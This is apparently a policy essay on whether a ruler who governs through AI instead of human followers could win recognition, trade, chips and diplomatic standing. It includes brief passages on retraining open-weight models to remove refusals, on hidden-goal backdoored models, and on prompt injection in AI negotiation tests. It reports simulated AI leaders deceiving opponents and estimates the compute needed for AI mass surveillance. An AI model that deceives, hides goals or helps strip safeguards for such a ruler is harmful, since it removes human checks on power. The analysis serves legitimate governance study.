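Myanmar's generals have tried to win acceptance by changing the form of their government. They held an election in three rounds between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, with no voting in about a fifth of the country's townships. Officials had dissolved Aung San Suu Kyi's party in 2023, and the army's party won easily. Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026 and began a campaign for recognition.

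Min Aung Hlaing's main supporters were the ones he already had, China and Russia. Both sent observers to the election, and Arab News reported in September that both supplied his government with arms, jets and diplomatic cover. China also has a pipeline across Myanmar and a long border to protect. In 2025 it pressed a rebel army to hand the northern town of Lashio back to the generals, which helped them more than a ceremony in Beijing would have. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, met Min Aung Hlaing twice that year.

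The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Myanmar belongs, has barred General Min Aung Hlaing from its summits since October 2021. In January 2026 the foreign minister of the Philippines, which held the chair, said that ASEAN had not endorsed Myanmar's election. The United States had imposed sanctions on the general and dozens of his colleagues. In 2022 Britain downgraded its ambassador to chargé d'affaires to avoid presenting credentials to him, and the army forced the envoy to leave.

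Small gestures can matter a good deal to a ruler without recognition. When Donald Trump sent Min Aung Hlaing a letter in July 2025 announcing a 40 per cent tariff, the general thanked him and asked him to lift sanctions.

Myanmar sells natural gas to Thailand and China, clothes to Europe and Japan, and beans to India. Thailand needs the gas for its power stations regardless of who governs Myanmar. Sanctions have changed who runs some of this trade more than they have stopped it. The European Union sanctioned the state oil and gas company in 2022, and the United States restricted financial services to it in 2023. TotalEnergies of France left the country's largest gas project, and a Thai company took over as operator.

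The trade in rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, depends more on who controls the mines than on who is recognized. China gets much of its supply of heavy rare earths from northern Myanmar. In October 2024 an ethnic rebel army captured the main mining area, and Chinese buyers then had to deal with the rebels, who taxed the exports. The ruling generals' good relations with Beijing did little to help them there. A solo ruler who held all his mines would be in a stronger position in this trade than the generals, even if he had diplomatic relations with fewer states.

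### Taiwan and Somaliland

The founder of a new state can take encouragement from Taiwan, which exported about $640 billion of goods in 2025 even though only about a dozen states, none of them a large economy, recognise its government. Its largest customer was the United States, which switched recognition to the People's Republic of China in 1979 but made up for much of what Taiwan lost by passing the Taiwan Relations Act the same year. Under the Act, American laws that refer to foreign countries or governments also apply to Taiwan, and Taiwan keeps its right to sue in American courts. Anderson notes that Congress cannot overturn the president's decision on recognition but can pass laws that imitate the effects of recognition.

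The United States and Taiwan deal with each other through nominally private offices. The American Institute in Taiwan, staffed by diplomats on leave from the State Department, issues visas and does most of the work of an embassy. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a category open to places that run their own trade policy, whether or not they are states. It used the same label in trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore in 2013.

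Dealing with other states without recognition has limits. Taiwan does not belong to the UN, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, and other countries hesitate to sign trade agreements with it for fear of China's reaction. When Lithuania let it open an office under the name "Taiwanese" in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization only weeks after China did, and with China's acquiescence. A founder's new state probably could not join that way if its parent state objected to everything.

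Taiwan had other advantages that a solo ruler could not easily reproduce. Its government held China's UN seat until 1971 and built its foreign ties while most of the West still recognised it. It has never formally declared a new state. American governments supported it for strategic reasons long before its factories became hard to replace, and its democracy later gave them another reason. Other states might work as hard to deal with a founder who controlled something equally valuable, but they would have to trust him enough to depend on him for it.

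Somaliland has had far less to offer. It sells livestock, mostly to Saudi Arabia, and has a port at Berbera on the Gulf of Aden. The port operator DP World, owned by the government of Dubai, agreed in 2016 to run and expand Berbera for 30 years. Somalia's parliament banned the company in 2018, but Somalia did not control the port, so work continued. In January 2024 landlocked Ethiopia signed a preliminary deal with Somaliland for access to its coast. Somaliland's president said Ethiopia would recognise his country in return. Somalia objected, Turkey mediated, and by the end of the year Ethiopia had reaffirmed Somalia's territorial integrity.

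Israel's recognition of Somaliland in December 2025 also owed much to location. Somaliland lies across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, where the Houthi movement had been firing missiles and drones at Israel. At an emergency Security Council meeting three days later, the United States defended Israel's right to recognise whom it liked but said its own policy had not changed. Most other members criticised the decision. In January 2026 Somalia cancelled all its agreements with the Emirates, including those on Berbera, but DP World said it would continue operating there.

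Most states recognise neither Taiwan nor Somaliland, so non-recognition cannot explain why Taiwan is rich and Somaliland is among the poorest places in the world. It probably hurts Somaliland more, though, because Taiwan can finance itself from exports and large reserves, while Somaliland cannot get the World Bank and International Monetary Fund loans that poor states rely on. A founder with a small territory and little to sell would be closer to Somaliland's position, unless his machines produced something that foreigners badly wanted.

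### North Korea, recognised and sanctioned

North Korea has the international recognition that these governments lack. It joined the UN in 1991 and has diplomatic relations with about 160 states. Its ruler, Kim Jong Un, can sign treaties, such as the one he signed with Vladimir Putin in June 2024, in which each country promised to help the other if attacked.

Recognition did not protect North Korea's trade. In 2017, after a series of missile tests and a nuclear test, the Security Council banned the country's exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, capped its oil imports and ordered states to send North Korean workers home within two years. South Korea's trade agency estimates that North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. The country's UN membership and its government's status did not change in those two years, so the fall of about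 nine-tenths is unusually clear evidence of how much sanctions can reduce a recognised state's trade. Afghanistan, which has perhaps one and a half times North Korea's population, exported several times as much in 2025 under a government that only Russia recognised.

The 2017 sanctions were so effective because China and Russia voted for them. China accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade, but it never cut the country off completely because it does not want the government there to collapse. Russia became more helpful to North Korea once it needed shells, and later soldiers, for its war in Ukraine. It supplied oil in return, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea also steals money, and the FBI held it responsible for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025,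 around six times the value of its recorded exports in 2018.

An incumbent solo ruler would start with Kim's legal advantages and could face the same kind of sanctions. The United States and Europe might impose their own if he used machines against his people, but sanctions that bind every UN member need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. He would be in serious trouble if he frightened China, Russia and the United States at the same time. If he kept one of them as a customer or an ally, he could probably go on trading, on whatever terms that government set.

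## What would the ruler's machines need from abroad?

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and clerks with AI would no longer need their loyalty, but he might depend on the companies that make his machines. Forethought treats those companies as a possible check on him. Its report recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and that developers build systems with limits that a customer cannot remove on his own.

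A regiment can refuse the ruler's order on the day he gives it, but if a foreign chipmaker stops deliveries, he can keep using the chips he already has. A company that rents him an AI model over the internet can cut him off within minutes. How much a foreign cutoff would hurt him therefore depends largely on what he owns and how long it lasts.

### Chips and the firms behind them

The hardest input to replace is the accelerator, a chip built for the many parallel calculations that AI models require. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones but does not make them. People often use its H100, released in 2022, as a unit of computing power. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, whose government few states recognise, made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC relies on a few toolmakers, above all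 Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

No small state could build its own advanced chip industry. China has spent decades and enormous sums on its industry, and still makes fewer and less advanced chips than the leading producers. A state that bought the chipmaking tools would still depend on their makers for regular servicing. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that the Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allied governments to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking tools destined for China.

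### Export controls in 2026

The United States can block sales of chips made in Taiwan because its export rules cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Before November 2026, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to about 40 countries, or to send them to any destination for a company based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Myanmar, Belarus, Iran and North Korea among the embargoed countries. The United States recognises China's government but not the Taliban, and restricts chip exports to both countries, so recognition alone would not get a solo ruler any chips.

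On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on computing rented from abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from a restricted country more than a threshold amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a company. The rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets BIS add other countries.

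A solo ruler whose country was not on any of these lists could probably import chips until Washington added it, but the rules could change. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, to China case by case (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped as of that month, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments.

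At the start of December 2026, no American law required anyone to verify where an exported chip was, but the proposed Chip Security Act would. Its March 2026 text gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips, which could be a location signal or just periodic inspections (quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Members of Congress were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Nvidia had said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

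The American chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, found location checks feasible at a non-trivial cost. It concluded that the checks would probably give investigators leads, but that they had significant shortcomings policymakers had largely overlooked. A location check also would not switch a chip off, so a ruler who already had the chips in his own country could turn inspectors away and keep using them.

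### How well the controls hold

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Many of the cases behind the estimate are allegations that no court has tested.

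These numbers suggest that the controls slow a great power's progress without stopping determined buyers. But if the ruler of a small state needed only 6,600 chips, one per cent of the central estimate, investigators could easily miss them. He might lack some of China's advantages, such as a large domestic market in which selling controlled chips is legal. Once the chips had arrived, though, foreign governments could do little about them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes the same point about China, describing American leverage as inherently limited once the chips and their users are inside the country.

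### Models can be copied and kept

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Some developers let customers use a model only through the developer's own computers, so they can refuse service. Others publish the weights of their models, which are then called *open-weight*, and anyone with suitable chips can download one and run it for as long as the hardware lasts. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

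A four-month lag would hardly matter to most rulers. If an open-weight model were good enough to run a police force, a solo ruler could copy it in an afternoon and never need the developer's permission again. He could also retrain it to remove any refusals the developer had built in. The limits that Forethought wants developers to enforce technically would therefore bind him only while he relied on someone else's computers. American export law would do little to stop him. The November rule repealed a control on model weights that BIS had never enforced and that had exempted published models.

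Owning a copy of a model also carries risks. The model might have a hidden loyalty to someone else, and researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. A government with many engineers might find such a flaw, but a ruler who had replaced his engineers with copies of the suspect model would have to rely on that model to inspect itself. His enemies could also study the same published weights for weaknesses.

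Developers might stop publishing their best models, too. The ruler would keep the model he had, but it would fall further behind the newest ones, and a small state could not train a comparable replacement with a few thousand chips. An outdated model would be a greater handicap against a foreign army than in controlling people who had nothing better.

### An illustration of hardware decay

If a share *f* of a ruler's working accelerators fails each year and he can replace none of them, the share still working after *n* years is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If *f* is 9 per cent, about 62 per cent (0.91^5) still work after five years.

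The 9 per cent comes from a training run at Meta. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3 per cent of the number of chips, or about 9 per cent over a year, the annual rate that TrendForce reported. Some of those accelerators may have returned to service after a repair or a restart, which would make the true rate of loss lower.

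Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a rate of one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, or about 17.5 per cent a year. This rate seems to count every unexpected interruption in Meta's training run, including network and software faults, because dividing the run's total chip-hours by all 419 interruptions gives almost the same number of hours.

Some evidence also suggests that chips can last longer. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. He also cites an online comment from someone whose university cluster had run for six years with under 20 per cent failures, or at most about 3.7 per cent a year. Amazon has an interest in long-lived chips, and the online comment is an anecdote.

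| Yearly failure rate | Basis | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | One university cluster | 89% | 83% | 69% |
| 9% | Accelerator and memory interruptions at Meta | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 17.5% | All interruptions at Meta | 56% | 38% | 15% |

A constant rate is a simplification, and results from one system may not carry over to another. Memory caused about a third of the 220 interruptions at Meta. But *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), which studied two and a half years of errors on an American research supercomputer, found memory to be more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the accelerator.

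To stockpile enough accelerators to keep 10,000 running for ten years, a ruler would have to buy 19,000 at the start, assuming that 9 per cent (900) fail each year and that spares last in storage. At about $30,000 each, they would cost $570 million, roughly a third of what Afghanistan exported in the ten months to January 2026. That is expensive for a poor country but possible, particularly for an incumbent who buys while suppliers still regard him as an ordinary customer.

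The illustration leaves out power, software and obsolescence. Obsolescence probably matters less to a ruler than to a company. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a cloud provider may retire a working chip because newer ones earn more from the same electricity. A police state does not sell its computing, so it can run old chips until they break. It might also be able to buy used ones cheaply, since an analyst quoted by SpaceDaily says AI chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years.

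### Power, robots and repairs

Electricity is easier for a ruler to secure than chips. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them, with servers and cooling, would need perhaps 14 megawatts. A small dam or a bank of generators could supply that. A country that imports its fuel would have to stockpile it or buy it from neighbours, and would also need foreign transformers and cooling equipment. Far more companies make these than make advanced chips. A data centre is hard to hide or move, so it would be an obvious target for a foreign air force or a saboteur.

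Robots and drones would be harder to maintain, and China has the most control over their parts. It makes most of the world's small drones and about nine-tenths of the rare-earth magnets used in electric motors. Even the American military depends on it. *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearDefense, describes how China banned exports of many critical minerals in 2025 and tried to cut American defence companies off from rare earths. It also criticises trade associations for lobbying to delay a ban on Chinese magnets and circuit boards in US defence purchases, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. The article argues for that ban, but the industry's requests for delay support its claim of dependence.

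Ukraine assembled more than two million drones in 2024, though many contained Chinese motors, batteries or electronics. A ruler could also assemble machines at home from imported parts and stockpile spares. But batteries age even in storage, and machines that walk or fly wear out faster than chips in a cooled building.

Nobody can yet buy robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Until robots can repair other robots, a solo ruler would need human mechanics, who could refuse to work as soldiers could.

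### Does policing need much computing?

Export controls aim mainly at frontier research, which uses hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A ruler who only wants to monitor his own population may need very few. If his country has 10 million people, and each of them hears, says, reads and writes a total of 15,000 words a day, a language model would have to process about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per person, or 200 billion a day. A medium-sized model that uses 20 billion of its weights for each token needs about 40 billion operations per token, or 8 × 10^21 a day. An Nvidia H100 accelerator working at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so roughly 230 of them could process all of it.

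That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and it excludes video and transcribing speech. Even so, it is well below the 750 H100s in the American rule. Surveillance has also worked with much older equipment. By 2017, five years before the H100 existed, police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang had a system that combined data from cameras, phones and checkpoints and flagged people for investigation.

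The objection therefore seems right about surveillance, but Xinjiang's police still had to visit, question and detain the people the system flagged, and the region hired tens of thousands of extra officers. A solo ruler would need machines to do that work. Countries commonly have about 300 police officers per 100,000 people, which would mean 30,000 in a country of 10 million. If he replaced each officer with one robot and a fifth of the robots wore out every year, he would need 6,000 new ones a year. Replacing civil servants would take more computing than surveillance, because the models would have to do the officials' work instead of just reading what people wrote. Defence against a foreign army that kept improving its AI might take far more. A supplier's refusal would do little to weaken his surveillance, but it could gradually leave him short of machines to enforce his orders.

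### A great power and a small importer

A solo ruler of the United States would start with Nvidia, the leading AI developers and more installed accelerators than any other country. Taiwan could still stop making his chips, the Netherlands and Japan could stop servicing his chipmaking tools, and China could withhold magnets. But if 9 per cent of his accelerators failed each year, he would still have nearly two-thirds of them after five years, and he could threaten or bargain with each of those suppliers in the meantime. He would probably have time to build up production at home before the losses endangered his rule.

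China's ruler would have the opposite strengths. China leads in drones, batteries and magnets, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. The country is weaker in advanced chips, as the scale of chip smuggling suggests, but it makes enough of its own to police its population even if every foreign supplier refused to sell to it.

The ruler of a small importing state could make almost none of this himself, but he would need much less of it. He could copy a model, buy a decade's worth of chips before anyone objected, and run them on local power. Robots and their parts would be his main weakness, and China would be the most likely supplier. If China agreed to sell, an American refusal would mostly raise his costs. If China refused as well, he could rule for some years on his stockpile, while his police force shrank and he looked for human recruits. Instead of depending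 on thousands of followers, any of whom could refuse him, he would depend on one foreign government that could cut off all his supplies at once. That government might use this power to influence how he ruled, perhaps so heavily that other states treated him as its puppet.

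## Can AI do a diplomat's work, and can force supply the rest?

A solo ruler who depended on one foreign supplier would have to bargain with it, and he would want relations with other governments so that he had alternatives. States employ diplomats for this. Diplomats spend much of their day reading, writing and talking, which AI systems already do well, but an embassy also needs the host government's permission to be there.

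### The five functions of an embassy

Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), as published by the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the functions of a diplomatic mission: representing the sending state, protecting its interests and nationals, negotiating with the host government, finding out by lawful means what is happening in the country and reporting it home, and promoting friendly economic, cultural and scientific relations. Under Article 2, states set up missions only by mutual consent.

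Reporting is the easiest of a diplomat's tasks to automate. An AI system in the ruler's own capital could read the host country's newspapers, court judgments and parliamentary debates overnight, without the host's approval. It would miss what a minister tells an ambassador in private, because the minister has to agree to that conversation. Promoting trade is nearly as easy, since software can find buyers for a country's coffee and answer their questions in any language. The host could still block the software's accounts, or object that a campaign aimed at its voters interfered in its internal affairs, which Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids diplomats to do.

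AI could also do the routine part of protecting nationals, such as renewing passports, translating documents and finding lawyers. But if one of the ruler's citizens is in a foreign prison, someone has to visit him in person. A separate 1963 treaty gives consular officers that right, but a government that does not recognise the ruler might refuse to accept his officers. A third country can sometimes provide this protection instead, as Switzerland has done for Americans in Iran since 1980, if both it and the host country agree.

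Under Article 4 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the sending state must obtain the host's approval, called *agrément*, for "the person" it proposes as head of mission, and the host can refuse without giving a reason. An AI system could draft every speech and answer every diplomatic note, but a human would have to present the credentials. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced a computer-generated spokeswoman, Victoria Shi, in 2024, but human officials write the consular announcements that the figure reads out.

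The ruler would not need many people. Article 5 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a state accredit one ambassador to several countries unless one of them objects, so twenty trusted relatives could thinly cover most of the world. But they would live beyond the reach of his police, and any of them could turn against him, as Myanmar's ambassador turned against the generals.

The United Nations' historical note *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* attributes the treaty's success partly to central rules that had been stable for more than 200 years, even though the methods of setting up embassies and communicating with them had changed radically. Embassies adopted the telegraph without waiting for a new treaty, and they will probably adopt AI in the same way. But the telegraph was a tool for ambassadors, so this precedent offers much less support for replacing an ambassador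 with a machine.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would keep corruption out of public procurement. DW reported that the official decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, and did not list it among the ministers. Albania's constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons.

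Thirty-nine opposition legislators challenged parts of two presidential decrees in the Constitutional Court. The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026, mainly on the grounds that the decrees laid down no general rules for it to review and that the legislators lacked standing. Its reasons appeared on 9 November. According to the Albanian news report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality, and held that responsibility for anything done through such a system stays with the official who has the legal power to act. They also said that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have ruled that only a natural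 person can be a minister.

The decrees remain in force, so Diella is still Rama's virtual minister, though not legally a minister. The agency that built Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

The Albanian judges' ruling on Diella binds no other country, and a solo ruler could write a constitution that let an AI system hold office, but he could not change the host country's law. If he sent a letter naming an AI system as ambassador, the host's foreign ministry could follow the Albanian judges and treat the system as equipment for which some human official is responsible.

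### AI systems as negotiators and advisers

Researchers have tested negotiation more directly than any other diplomatic function. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. Each one bargained with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

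When AI systems negotiated with each other, those whose instructions put more weight on warmth reached deals more often but got less out of them, while dominant negotiators got more. Some participants also succeeded with prompt injection, which means inserting text into the conversation that the other side's model follows as an instruction. Human diplomats can be fooled, but they do not usually obey orders written in the other delegation's letters. A ruler who let an AI system negotiate without supervision would be exposed to prompt injection in every exchange.

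The competition used an old and inexpensive model, and selling a chair is very different from settling a border. It also didn't test an unrecognised ruler's main difficulty, finding governments willing to negotiate with him, because the organisers assigned every negotiator a partner.

A ruler can take foreign-policy advice from AI without anyone's permission. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Some models recommended escalation significantly more than others. Qwen2 72B was among the more aggressive, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the milder. The models also often gave China and Russia less aggressive advice than they gave the United States and Britain. These models are now well out of date, but the differences suggest that a ruler's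 choice of model could tilt his foreign policy without his noticing, particularly if he had dismissed the officials who might have challenged its advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. They tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about what those opponents believed. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Under acute pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. A simulation between models cannot predict how human governments would respond to a threat, but these results are a good reason not to leave a dispute over recognition to an AI system, because such disputes usually end when one side accepts something it had refused.

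### Persuading strangers and persuading governments

The evidence that AI can persuade is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

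Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control chat did. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them former world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, after choosing the topics and spending about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later the researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

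Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters. The systems wrote nearly 300 words per message, almost instantly. When the researchers held them to about 50 words per message and a human typing speed, the lead disappeared. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

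The last experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. The AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group's, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving, made about four and a half months after the first.

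Unlike someone taking an online survey, a foreign minister has instructions, a legal adviser and probably an AI system of his own to check the claims. His ministry may also take three weeks to reply, which would cancel the advantage in speed. A solo ruler might do better trying to make voters in other countries less hostile to him, but the effect would wear off, so he would need to keep reaching them on platforms that other governments and foreign companies control.

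### Why force at home cannot supply recognition

Better diplomats, human or artificial, can only ask for acceptance. A simple argument says that a ruler's force cannot get it for him either:

1. Recognition is an act of another state's government.
2. Force that a ruler uses at home does not reach that government.
3. So force at home cannot supply recognition.

The first premise holds for acceptance by other states, which is what the solo ruler wants, but it may fail for legal status. Control of the country may make a ruler its government in law whether or not other states agree to deal with him. According to Hasar, some governments have said that they do not recognise the Taliban politically as the Afghan people's legitimate representative, but have not disputed that the Taliban are Afghanistan's government in law.

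The second premise is mostly true, but a ruler can put pressure on foreign governments by having his police arrest their citizens who live in or visit his country. He can also use his border to pressure them. After Belarus's disputed election of 2020, several European states refused to recognise Alexander Lukashenko as its legitimate president. In 2021 his government helped thousands of migrants to reach the Polish and Lithuanian borders. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, phoned him twice that November. Critics said the calls gave him the standing that Europe had denied him, but he gained little else. The European Union did not change its view of the election, and it imposed more sanctions the next month.

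Force at home can still help a ruler gain recognition indirectly. If he controls his territory, he can offer other governments things they want, which is partly why Russia recognised the Taliban. Those governments decide whether that is reason enough to recognise him. The argument therefore shows that force at home cannot produce recognition by itself, but not how often recognition follows.

### Bribes, threats and waiting

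The governments that decide whether to recognize a state can also be bribed, threatened or worn down, and this is a more serious objection than any quibble about the premises. A ruler might win recognition without convincing anyone that he was entitled to rule, if he could make refusal worse for other governments than acceptance.

Bribery works best on small states. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, in December 2009, reportedly after asking Russia for $50 million in aid. Tuvalu recognised them in 2011 and withdrew in 2014 when it established relations with Georgia. Such recognitions are cheap but do little to persuade other states. Large states also make deals over recognition. In December 2020 the United States recognised Morocco's sovereignty over Western Sahara, most of which Morocco has held since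 the 1970s, as Morocco agreed to resume relations with Israel.

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the person who gave it. The usual example of both is the treatment of Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia. In the early hours of 15 March 1939, Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and Hácha signed his country over to Hitler.

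These rules have gaps. A group of developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well as force. The drafting conference condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration, so a ruler who obtained a treaty by cutting off a neighbour's electricity might be able to keep the treaty. A state that complains of force also has to prove it. In 1973 the International Court of Justice said there was little doubt that a treaty concluded under the threat of force was void, but it would not release Iceland from a 1961 agreement with Britain on the basis of a vague reference to the Royal Navy. Recognition is usually a declaration by one state rather than a treaty, so Article 52 does not apply to it directly, though lawyers would probably extend the principle. The threat itself would be unlawful in any case. On Hasar's account of the rule against intervention, a state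 may not coerce another on matters the other is free to decide, and these normally include recognition.

Even a frightened or greedy government has a legal duty not to recognise a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm. Such breaches include aggression as well as the denial of self-determination. The modern practice goes back to 1932, when the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that his country would not accept Japan's conquest of Manchuria. Nearly all members of the League of Nations refused to recognise Manchukuo, the state Japan set up there, but Italy and Germany eventually did, and it lasted until the Soviet army destroyed it in 1945. In August 1990 the Security Council declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void and told all states not to recognise it. A military coalition drove Iraq out six months later.

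This duty would be most useful against a solo ruler who invaded a neighbour or founded a state on conquered land, and would seldom apply to a coup at home.

Power has prevailed anyway in some cases. India seized the Portuguese colony of Goa in December 1961, and a Soviet veto kept the Security Council from acting. Portugal refused to accept the loss until its dictatorship fell, then recognised Indian sovereignty by treaty at the end of 1974. Few people wanted Portugal back, which helped India. Morocco's case is harder to reconcile with the law, because the people of Western Sahara have never had the vote on independence that the United Nations promised them. In October 2025 the Security Council nevertheless endorsed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for talks.

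Waiting for recognition does not always work. The United States refused for 51 years to recognize the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, even though the Soviet Union controlled all three and had nuclear weapons. They became independent again in 1991. A sole ruler might find waiting easier than most rulers do, since he would have no generals growing tired of isolation and no elections to lose. But he could wait only as long as he lived, unless he had arranged a succession.

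On this record, force and money can secure some recognitions, and great powers can secure more valuable ones. In each case the ruler has to be able to sustain the aid, concessions or fear that won the foreign government's decision. His spending on robots and surveillance at home does not help him do that.

### Promises that nobody at home can enforce

Recognition gives a ruler the standing to make agreements, but other governments also have to believe he will keep them. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly through *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. James Fearon set out the theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A president who threatens war in public and then backs down may lose votes, so a foreign opponent has reason to take the threat seriously. Fearon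 wrote about threats, but a similar logic applies to promises. If a leader would lose office for breaking a treaty, other governments can rely on it more.

Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage. Jessica Weeks disputed this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that many autocrats also answer to people who can remove them, such as a party committee or a group of officers. The cost makes a leader credible only if these people can coordinate against him, they dislike his backing down, and foreigners can see that they could punish him. Weeks tested the idea on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by checking whether the target of a threat or a show of force responded with military action. Most kinds of autocracy did about as well as democracies, but targets more often resisted personalist regimes, in which one man controls appointments and the security services.

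A solo ruler fails the first of Weeks's conditions almost by definition, because he has no followers who could combine against him. Even a personalist dictator has bodyguards and generals who might. Her data include no ruler without followers, but he would be an extreme case of the type her theory treats as the least credible.

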